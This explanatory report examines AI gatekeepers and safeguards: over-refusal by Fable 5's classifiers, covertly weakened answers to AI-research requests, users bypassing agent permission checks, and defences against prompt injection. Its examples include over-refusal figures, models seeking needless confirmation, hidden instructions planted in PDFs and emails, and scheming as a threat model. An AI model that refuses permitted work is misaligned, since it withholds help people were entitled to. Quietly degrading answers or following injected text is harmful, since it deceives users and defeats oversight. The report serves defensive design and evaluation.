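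### Who ran into the blocks

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average combined many people who never saw a block with a few who saw one nearly every time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

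*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that nearly every session on his account fell back on the first turn, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said the model had read no files by then, so it is unclear what set off the classifier.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score on a set of economically useful tasks fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have refused more than a third of those questions. Biologists were mostly using Opus 4.8 as a result,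 though the classifiers made little difference to programmers.

The cybersecurity classifiers then became stricter. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws Fable 5 had found for the researchers. The stricter classifier therefore added little direct protection, though it helped get the model back to its users.

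By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced that a revised classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. With comments from experts, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more of their clinical work.

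Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest rates of false blocks. But Anthropic thinks the classifier should block research that could serve either medicine or weapons, so refusing to help a vaccine researcher counts as a correct block.

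Anthropic published no miss rate from before or after the revision. It reported only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. A developer can cut fallbacks by building a classifier that distinguishes cases better or by letting more borderline cases through, and Anthropic describes doing both. Without miss rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from each, or whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

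### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 initially answered requests for help developing frontier language models, for example with the infrastructure to train them, but Anthropic secretly made the answers less effective instead of blocking the requests or sending them elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage describing this from the original system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

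Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies restricting these requests by citing the company's terms of service and the safety concern that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky models without comparable safeguards.

Most of the anger was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Lambert was less troubled by the visible filters, and accepted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on the site Interconnects,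 that Anthropic was within its rights to use them.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests did. Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, includes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because it must be robust against people probing for its limits. An invisible one can be narrower, with "very few false positives", and ready sooner. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might see more false blocks while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

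The trade-off Anthropic described is real, but users could never have checked its claim that there were few false positives. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the software weakened it or the model made an ordinary mistake, so they have nothing specific to report. They might also rely on the answer. Subtly worse training code could spoil a long and expensive training run, whereas a refusal would waste some time. The secrecy also gave other users a reason to doubt their answers, although nearly all of those answers were unaffected.

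### How friction makes people less safe

Users can respond to frequent interruptions by removing the check. Trębacz and colleagues titled one section of their account of Codex "Approval friction harms security". They found users who let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, and one who had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

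Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts and started 25% of interactive sessions with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. It also found that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had a rule allowing a whole programming language, which permits almost as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those last two figures are shares of all users or only of users with rules.

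These figures are for prompts shown to people, which a gatekeeper is partly meant to reduce. Gusto adopted Claude Code's gatekeeper because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to turn the checks off. But a gatekeeper that makes too many false blocks gives people the same reason to stop using it.

Suppose a gatekeeper catches 89% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's did in the study with paid testers, and users bypass it in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in every session, it stops 0.75 × 0.89, or about 67%, of them. A stricter version that catches 95% would stop about 71% if the bypass rate stayed the same. But if its extra false blocks raised that rate to 30%, it would stop 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, slightly less than before. A laboratory test of the gatekeeper would show only the improvement from 89% to 95%.

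### Delay, expense and unfinished work

Every reviewed action has to wait for at least one more model to run. In April 2026, Codex's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking set to low reasoning, although more powerful models had done better in OpenAI's tests. A slower reviewer would make fewer mistakes but would delay every action it checked, including the 99% it approved.

A gatekeeper adds a delay compared with running everything unchecked, but it can save hours compared with waiting for a person. Anthropic reports that business customers using the gatekeeper complete about 25% more pull requests, though teams that adopt it may already have been more productive.

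The second model also costs money. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on most Claude Code plans for the gatekeeper's tokens, which removed one reason to switch it off. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus can still cost users more. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text produced so far, then separately for Opus's answer. It gives a credit for reprocessing the conversation on Opus, but a user whose harmless question triggered the classifier still pays for the unfinished answer.

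The loss from abandoned work is harder to see, because nobody records what an agent would have finished. In the Codex snapshot, the agent stopped for the user three times in 10,000 actions. At that rate, if stops are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight has about a 26% chance of stopping at least once, though some of those stops would be justified.

A redirect can also disrupt long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models midway. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

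### When the gatekeeper gives no answer

A gatekeeper can also hold up work without judging it, when it times out or its server is down. Claude Code then reports that it "cannot determine the safety" of the action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that this usually passes quickly. But on Amazon's cloud service, the failure can repeat until the customer's account has access to the gatekeeper model. An automated job set up without that access could stall at its first reviewed action, even if that action is harmless.

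*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes how Codex also fails closed, denying an action when its review times out. But Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from real denials. After a timeout, it is reasonable for the agent to try the same action again, since there may be nothing wrong with it. If Codex reported every timeout as a denial, a brief outage could make the agent give up on a sound plan.

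As of October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* stated that if the filter for its Azure OpenAI service was down or too slow, the request would complete without it. The response carried an error marker but otherwise looked like a normal success. If a developer hadn't written code to check for the marker, the application would pass unfiltered text to its users without anyone noticing.

Whether a gatekeeper should fail open or closed depends, like its threshold, on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Suppose a gatekeeper fails to judge 1,000 outputs, one of which is harmful. Failing open lets the harmful one through, while failing closed blocks 999 harmless ones. Failing closed is therefore better only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false block. That could easily be true for an agent that can delete a company's data, particularly if the agent can try again a minute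 later, but it may not be for a chatbot that helps with homework.

A gatekeeper is more likely to time out on long or complicated material, and an attacker may be able to make it fail on purpose. The outputs it fails to review are therefore not a random sample, and they may be harmful more often than the rest. If one in ten of them is harmful, blocking them all (failing closed) is better than releasing them all whenever releasing a harmful output is more than nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A designer needs to know which kinds of output the gatekeeper fails on as well as how often it fails.

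Software can also pass the decision to a person. If Claude Code's gatekeeper is unavailable when a session begins, the session starts with manual approval, which keeps a check in place as long as someone is there to respond.

### Reducing false blocks

Narrower rules improved the revised biology classifier, and coding agents need them too. By default, Claude Code's gatekeeper treats most of a company's other code repositories and storage as external, and it may block routine uploads to them until someone lists them as trusted. OpenAI advises Codex users to check the sandbox settings first if harmless actions keep needing review. The user can give the agent access to one more folder or allow one specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Allowing every command that begins with "python" would also end the interruptions, but it would remove most of the protection.

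Narrow rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. Successive versions of Claude Code have added dozens of actions to the list that the gatekeeper blocks by default, along with exceptions. One rule stops the agent from rewriting a saved change it has already sent to a server, unless it made the change in the same session and is correcting only the description. Such exceptions prevent some false blocks, but developers have to think of each one first.

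No rule based on content can separate some legitimate requests from harmful ones, because a chemist and a poisoner could ask the same question in the same words. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

A second check on flagged cases removed most of Claude Code's false blocks, but it also led to more misses. It has the same limit, because it helps only when a more careful reading of the same material can reveal the right answer. The right answer to the snake venom question depends on who is asking and why, and the material doesn't include that information.

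Anthropic addresses overblocking through verified access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field more permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and a similar programme for Opus covers defensive cybersecurity. Such schemes let the gatekeeper apply different rules to different people, which a threshold cannot do. However, they help only those who apply and qualify. A student or independent researcher may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Verification also confirms only a person's identity, which is indirect evidence of their intent, and someone else could take over a verified account.

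When a gatekeeper wrongly blocks an action, a person can correct the mistake on appeal. In Claude Code and Codex, users can challenge a denial themselves. If appeals are frequent, people will start approving them by reflex, which is the problem the gatekeeper was supposed to solve. Having no appeal can be worse, because users may leave the gated mode and lose the gatekeeper's protection against everything else. A Claude Code user might do this if they need to send data out in a way its gatekeeper never approves.

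Fable's users have less recourse. They can only reword a blocked request, accept an answer from Opus, or send feedback, which may improve the classifier later but doesn't get their question answered. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false blocks. Because of this, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions.

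These corrections can start only if the user knows that a block occurred. Anthropic's apps show a notice, but at launch Claude Code recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing. Famulare called it a "silent switch". A notice does help people probe the safeguard, as Anthropic argued when it defended its hidden limits, but it also made it possible for Famulare's complaint, and many others like it, to reach the company in the first days after launch.

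## When should fixed rules make the final decision?

A gatekeeper model judges each case, so it can misjudge any of them. For some actions, a designer can use a fixed rule instead. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the rule "No agent may delete the branch called main from the shared server" by checking each command against a list.

Code that applies fixed rules can't be persuaded to make an exception, because it doesn't evaluate justifications. It makes the same decision about the same command every time, within microseconds. An auditor can read the code and work out which commands it will block before anyone relies on it.

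### The argument from guarantees

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that training cannot turn a language model into a security boundary. Any such model, including a gatekeeper, reads its instructions and its evidence as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream proves where a passage came from. Even the markers that label a passage as the user's are tokens, which an attacker can imitate. The model therefore has to infer from the wording which passages are instructions, and an attacker can word a passage to look like one.

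Databases once had a similar flaw. Programs built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command into the box for their name. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database no longer ran the text as part of the command.

Bhattarai and Vu propose the Trinity Defense Architecture, which has three parts. First, the model can only propose actions from a finite list, such as reading a document or sending an email, and ordinary software allows or denies each one. Second, data carries labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential", and the software stops confidential data from moving somewhere less protected unless someone explicitly releases it. Third, the component that reads untrusted material can't carry out actions. Suppose a PDF contains hidden instructions for an AI research assistant to email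 out the user's private key. The model may propose the email, but the software won't send it because the key is labeled confidential.

The argument for fixed rules is strong where an attacker can keep trying. A 5% success rate is too high if one success leaks a password. But the guarantee is only that correctly written software never carries out an action its policy denies, and the policy may still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that being deterministic doesn't make its own rules correct. Bhattarai and Vu also concede that their design doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions, such as a harmful email from a user who is allowed to send email. They set targets for a working system, including a false-block rate below 5%, but don't report testing one.

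### Tracking where data came from

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an earlier design that uses two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but the instruction never reaches a model that can act on it.

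The protection here comes from limiting what each model can access, not from having one judge the other. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that it also has a gap. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, the quarantined model may have to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan would be correct, but the document would go to the wrong person.

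DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program with three steps:

1. Fetch the last email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract an address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

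A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted, and a hidden instruction can't change that tag even if it fools the quarantined model. Before the third step, the interpreter applies a rule that reminders may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is already trusted under the user's policies, the message goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user.

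This protection makes the agent less useful. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites CaMeL's main result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without CaMeL. It also cites losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, and the user may have to answer another question for each unfamiliar recipient.

The tracking also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose the plan sends a file to the whole team if an email contains the word "urgent", and otherwise only to Bob. Both addresses are trusted, so the recipient may keep its trusted tag even though whoever wrote the email determined which one was used.

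### Limiting where an agent can act

Chrome restricts its browsing agent by website. Parker describes two "origin sets" for each task, an origin being roughly a site's address. The agent may read sites in the first set, and may read, click and type on sites in the second. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe might be allowed to read the recipe site and fill a basket at the grocer's. The browser doesn't show the model anything from other sites, including adverts embedded in a page the agent is reading. Even if the recipe page hijacked the agent, the agent couldn't open the user's bank account or send data to a site outside the second set.

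Chrome uses a variant of its critic model to decide whether a new site is relevant to the task, because relevance depends on what the user meant. The browser then enforces that decision. The model checks each site once instead of every click, but a site it wrongly approves stays open for the rest of the session.

Other parts of the design use no model. A fixed check lets the agent write only known public web addresses, because an address can carry private data to the site's owner. The agent must also ask the user before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The simpler version that Parker described in December 2025 tracked only the second set.

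### Approvals that an agent can't forge

When one agent reviews an action and another carries it out, the approval passes between them as a message. If the message is only text, any agent that can write "approved" can fake it.

Signing approvals prevents an attacker from forging or altering them. The reviewer's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the approval's contents, then attaches the code to the approval. The executor, the program that carries out the action, checks that the code matches the contents. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching code for new or altered contents.

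*AGENTCAP* (2026) ties an approval to one job by specifying the agent, the action, the resource it affects, the session, an expiry time and the number of calls permitted. The agent can pass the approval on to a subagent, but only for the same action and resource, with no more calls and no later expiry.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested such approvals in a four-agent pipeline on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. They replaced the reviewing agent with a compromised program that held the signing key and approved everything. Every unsafe action ran when the pipeline had no protection, but none ran when the executor required a valid signature and also checked each action against a separate policy.

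The policy alone blocked the unsafe actions in that test. When Safin and colleagues removed it and kept the signatures, the unsafe actions ran again, because a stolen key produces valid signatures. A signature shows who approved an action but doesn't show whether the policy permits it. The researchers didn't test an attacker without the key, which is the case signatures are meant for.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found two more requirements by trying to break an approval system. The first version approved a description of the action, so someone could get a harmless script approved and then swap its contents. In two of seven such tests, the swapped script deleted a decoy file. Tying the approval to the exact bytes of the script blocked the swapped script in all seven tests. A later version let an agent use the same approval twice, until Jing made each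 approval expire after one use.

### What a rule can't tell

These mechanisms all check facts about an action, such as where an address came from or who signed an approval, but they cannot determine whether a permitted action is what the user meant.

Yu and colleagues built a gate for a banking agent that allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. They planted instructions to send money to an attacker, and the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made the planted payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

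The same rule also blocked legitimate requests. One user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appeared only in that file. The gate blocked the payment because an attacker's account number would also arrive in a file.

How a fixed rule affects task success therefore depends on the task. On a test of airline customer service, Yu and colleagues' gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, though on single attempts that gain could be due to chance. Breaking the policy usually made the task fail anyway, so the gate rarely blocked useful work. On tasks where the agent had to act on what it found by reading, the gate lowered success by up to 76 percentage points.

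Fixed rules also depend on the judgement of whoever writes them, and that writer can make mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, and "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so nobody could have got past the first step. When the researchers switched off the automatic checks that catch such errors, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

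### Models and a gate on dangerous commands

Jing also compared models with a gate made of ordinary software. Three models received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. They judged 150 cases five times each, choosing whether to run the command, ask for approval or refuse. Some commands were harmless, some openly dangerous, and some dangerous but disguised.

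The models made opposite errors. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and never refused anything. The other two often delayed harmless work by asking for confirmation. Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.0% of its calls on harmless cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. Even at the setting that should minimise randomness, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

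| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Gate with sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 |

The table makes the models look worse than they were, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone would grant its own request. But the models had been told to seek approval, so they were following their instructions when they asked.

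A follow-up, Jing's *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026), distinguishes failing to refuse a command from running it immediately. Of 99 commands that the gate denies, the three models usually failed to refuse between 82% and 98%. They would have run far fewer immediately: 24.2% for Claude Opus 5, 4.0% for DeepSeek and 52.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are rough, because Jing reached the models through another company's service and couldn't confirm which model had answered.

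The fairer way of counting depends on who receives the question. A careful person would refuse most of these requests, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. DeepSeek's low figure also had a drawback, since it asked about 65% of the commands that the gate allowed.

The gate's 7.7% needs a similar correction. With no gate, 98.3% of the disguised attacks got through. Rules that matched the text of a command cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of checks cut it to 30.8%. The remaining drop to 7.7% came from the operating system's sandbox. The sandbox also caused all six false blocks, because it allowed the agent into fewer folders than the gate did.

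Jing estimated the 7.7% with a simulation of the sandbox. When the commands ran for real, 5 of the 66 (7.6%) that tested the sandbox took effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

Jing concludes that rules and models can each catch what the other misses. A rule that looks for certain text can miss a deletion written in an unusual way, which a model may recognise from its meaning. Wording that sounds like authorisation can mislead a model but has no effect on a rule. This fits Yang's finding that a set of rules and one model judge seldom missed the same action. Jing suggests combining the two but did not test this.

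### What a policy gate can know

The follow-up study moved the gate from Windows to Linux and looked for the limits of the information it relies on. Other software first works out which program a command would run and which files it would affect, and the gate decides from those facts rather than by matching text. Jing tried it on 65 scripts, eight of them harmless. Without the gate, 25 scripts did something forbidden, but none did with it. All eight harmless scripts ran with the gate in place.

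The gate has no information about why someone wants a file deleted. It also checks each statement in a script separately, so it can't account for how one line affects the next. It covers only files and programs, so it can't assess what a network request might do.

Some of its errors were ordinary bugs. One badly formed command produced an empty list of affected files, so the gate had nothing to deny and allowed the command. Rules can also change meaning when they move between systems. One Windows rule protected a folder through a variable whose name works in capitals or lower case. Linux treats the two spellings as different names, so the same rule would protect something else there.

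Engineers can search fixed rules for such faults systematically, which is an advantage over using a model. Jing put 50 deliberate errors into the gate, one at a time, and the tests caught 46. Each of the four misses could be traced to a specific cause, such as a missing test case. But one person wrote the rules, the errors and the tests, so they may all share a blind spot.

### A combined design

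Claude Code combines rules with a model. According to Anthropic, the software enforces its permission rules whatever the model decides. It applies rules that deny an action or require a person's approval before the gatekeeper, and it enforces the denials even when a user has bypassed the other checks. An administrator can set denials that no user can override.

Suppose a company uses this design for its shared branches. One rule allows the agent to list branches, and another forbids it to delete main. The gatekeeper model decides about the other branches.

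| Proposed action | Fixed rule | Gatekeeper model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches | Allow | Not asked | Runs |
| Delete main | Deny | Not asked | Blocked |
| Delete 14 old branches after "clean up old branches" | None | Veto | Blocked |
| Delete the same 14 after the user names them | None | Approve | Runs |

The model can block actions that the rules leave open, but it can't permit one that they forbid. If someone misleads the model, the team may lose 14 old branches but not the main branch.

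Whether to forbid an action outright depends on how much risk remains after the model has approved it. Suppose one in ten of the agent's attempts to delete a shared branch is unwanted, and the model approves 10% of the unwanted attempts and blocks 2% of the wanted ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it approves 10 unwanted deletions and 882 wanted ones, so about 1.1% of its approvals are mistakes.

With a ban, someone has to spend 15 minutes deleting each branch by hand. If the team would lose a working day, or 480 minutes, after wrongly deleting an old branch, the threshold is 15/(15 + 480), or 3%. The model's approvals carry less risk than that, so the model should decide. If the team would lose five days after deleting main, the threshold falls to 15/(15 + 2,400), or 0.6%, and the ban is better. A ban therefore suits actions that do great damage and that people seldom need an agent to perform.

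The gatekeeper can misread entries in its list of things to block regardless of what the user says. Anthropic lets organisations add entries in plain English, and the gatekeeper has to interpret them like any other instruction.

The permission rules that run before the gatekeeper need no interpretation, but many of them match only the start of a command. A rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push when an option comes between the two words. Organisations can install a script that inspects the whole command. Setting the server to refuse any deletion of the main branch is more reliable, because it works however the agent writes the command.

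Adding a model to a set of rules can make some results worse. *AgentTrust* tested a model that judged each action its rules hadn't blocked. The combination was expected to improve every measure. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked more harmless ones, often because the model lacked information about the project's policies or about whether it was looking at a test system.

Adding rules to a set of models can also achieve little. Yang found that extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a panel of three model judges had missed. Designers would do better to start with the actions the model lets through when choosing which rules to write.

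## Can a gatekeeper supervise a model more capable than itself?

A gatekeeper model is itself an AI system that people have to trust, which leads to the regress objection. If developers could train a gatekeeper to recognise and refuse harmful actions reliably, they could train the primary model the same way, and it wouldn't propose those actions. If they can't, the gatekeeper needs its own gatekeeper, which needs another, and so on.

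In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) point out that if a filter is as powerful as the model it checks, someone still has to align the filter. If they succeed, it is unclear why anyone would keep using the untrusted model. A weaker gatekeeper avoids that problem but may not understand what it is approving.

Today's gatekeepers mostly catch mistakes, and the objection is weak when that is their purpose. The agent that tried to delete the shared branches had misread a vague request. A second copy of the same model, with no task to finish, can catch that error, and it is useful as long as it doesn't make all the same mistakes. The objection is much stronger if the primary model has aims its developers did not intend, because the training that failed to prevent those aims may also have failed on the gatekeeper. Trębacz and colleagues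 warn against treating Codex's reviewer as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions.

### Is the gatekeeper's job easier?

One reply is that approving an action is a narrower task than choosing and carrying it out. This makes a gatekeeper easier to train and test, but a yes-or-no question can still be very hard. Ball and colleagues imagine an AI system whose complex plan for cutting a company's costs subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. A gatekeeper would need to understand the business well to notice this. It could refuse every plan it doesn't understand, but it would then reject many of the plans that made the more capable model worth using.

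Another reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The same is true of some safety questions. If someone reports a flaw in a program and supplies an input that triggers it, a gatekeeper can run the program on that input to confirm the flaw. But if the primary model says its program has no flaws, no single input can confirm that claim. Checking is easy only when an answer comes with evidence that a weaker system can verify, and a claim that an action is harmless usually doesn't.

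Ball and colleagues proved that filtering prompts before they reach a model can be infeasible, even in principle, if the filter runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model that produces harmful output in response to prompts the filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the filter would reject innocent prompts at the same rate as harmful ones. The proof assumes that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain amount of computing time, which the model has and the filter lacks.

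A related theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even those that run for longer than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. The deletion of a team's main branch is easy to recognise as harmful, and Ball and colleagues grant that a filter is trivial to build for harm that is easy to recognise.

These theorems show that some models defeat every such filter, but the models in the proofs behave in contrived ways. Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, including one used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The theorems also assume that the filter can't see inside the model, so they don't rule out probes.

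A third reply is that the gatekeeper needs no goals. The primary model has to pursue its user's goals despite obstacles, and training it to do so may give it goals of its own. A gatekeeper only has to predict what an action will do. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world, and tries to build intelligence while limiting the other two. If that works, the regress stops, because developers would make the gatekeeper trustworthy by leaving out goals, which an agent needs. But a gatekeeper without goals can still be wrong, and a more capable model may propose actions whose effects it can't foresee.

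In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes getting reliable judgements from several systems that nobody trusts individually. This works only if they don't collude. He argues that designers can make collusion very difficult by using many systems with different training and opposing objectives, limiting how they communicate, and giving each a single decision with no memory of earlier ones. Any one critic could then expose a deception, so it would succeed only if all of them took part.

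Most of these conditions are practical, and a gatekeeper that judges each action in a fresh call already meets some of them. But systems that don't collude can still make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges had no incentive to collude, and they still shared many of their errors.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers had to supervise complex software with something simpler long before language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a small decision module hands control to the simple one whenever the next step could lead to a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose main flight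 controller has a backup based on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Suppose complex software drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, which reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A lorry is parked 43 metres ahead. The decision module checks every tenth of a second, in which the car travels 2 metres. It lets the driving software continue for one more step, leaving 41 metres, but not for another, which would leave 39. The brakes come on and the car stops a metre short of the lorry. (A real module would also allow for the car speeding up during that tenth of a second.)

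The module can't drive, and it doesn't need to understand why the driving software commands the car to continue. It gives the same protection whether that software is brilliant, broken or hostile, as long as the software can move the car only through commands that the module checks. This answers the regress objection, because people trust the module on the basis of a proof that it works, which they can't produce for the driving software.

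Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues described a shield that engineers compute in advance from a model of the environment and a safety rule. The shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or check each action the program chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

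In this small grid, a robot moves one cell at a time, or stays put, and must not fall into the pit. If it steps onto the ice, it slides one more cell in the same direction, whatever it does.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Floor | Goal |
| 2 | Floor | Ice | Pit |
| 3 | Floor | Floor | Floor |

The shield must block the two moves that lead directly into the pit, down from C1 and up from C3. The engineers find the other dangerous moves by working backwards. A robot that moves right from A2 onto the ice will slide into the pit, and no action can save it once it is sliding, so the shield must block that move too. Moving down from B1 onto the same ice is safe because the robot slides to B3. No other cell leaves the robot without a safe move, so the shield blocks only these three moves. The learning program is free to find the best route using the rest.

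Both guarantees depend on accurate knowledge of the world. If the road is wet and the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the lorry at about 8.5 metres per second. If a sliding robot drifts to its left 5% of the time, the move down from B1, which the shield allows, drops it in the pit just as often.

Designers therefore need to know which states count as harmful, how the world responds to each action (or at least the worst it could do), and what state it is in now. They also need a fallback that is always safe. A coding agent usually has one, because the software can decline to run the command. Doing nothing is not a safe fallback for an aircraft in flight or a power grid. But the coding agent's designers have trouble defining which states are harmful, because a list of the server's states doesn't show which branches the team still needs.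 Permission rules and CaMeL require less knowledge of the world, because they restrict commands and the movement of data without predicting the effects.

### The gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to extend such guarantees to powerful AI through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple, known as davidad. In November 2024, ARIA (2024) described using advanced AI systems to build a "gatekeeper" AI for one application at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The gatekeeper would keep other AI agents within limits that people had agreed on for that application.

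Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose the primary model proposes a new program for controlling a power grid. A world model describes mathematically how the grid behaves, including how demand varies and what happens when a power station fails. A safety specification states what is acceptable, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. If it succeeds, the proof serves as a certificate that anyone can audit, and the program can run.

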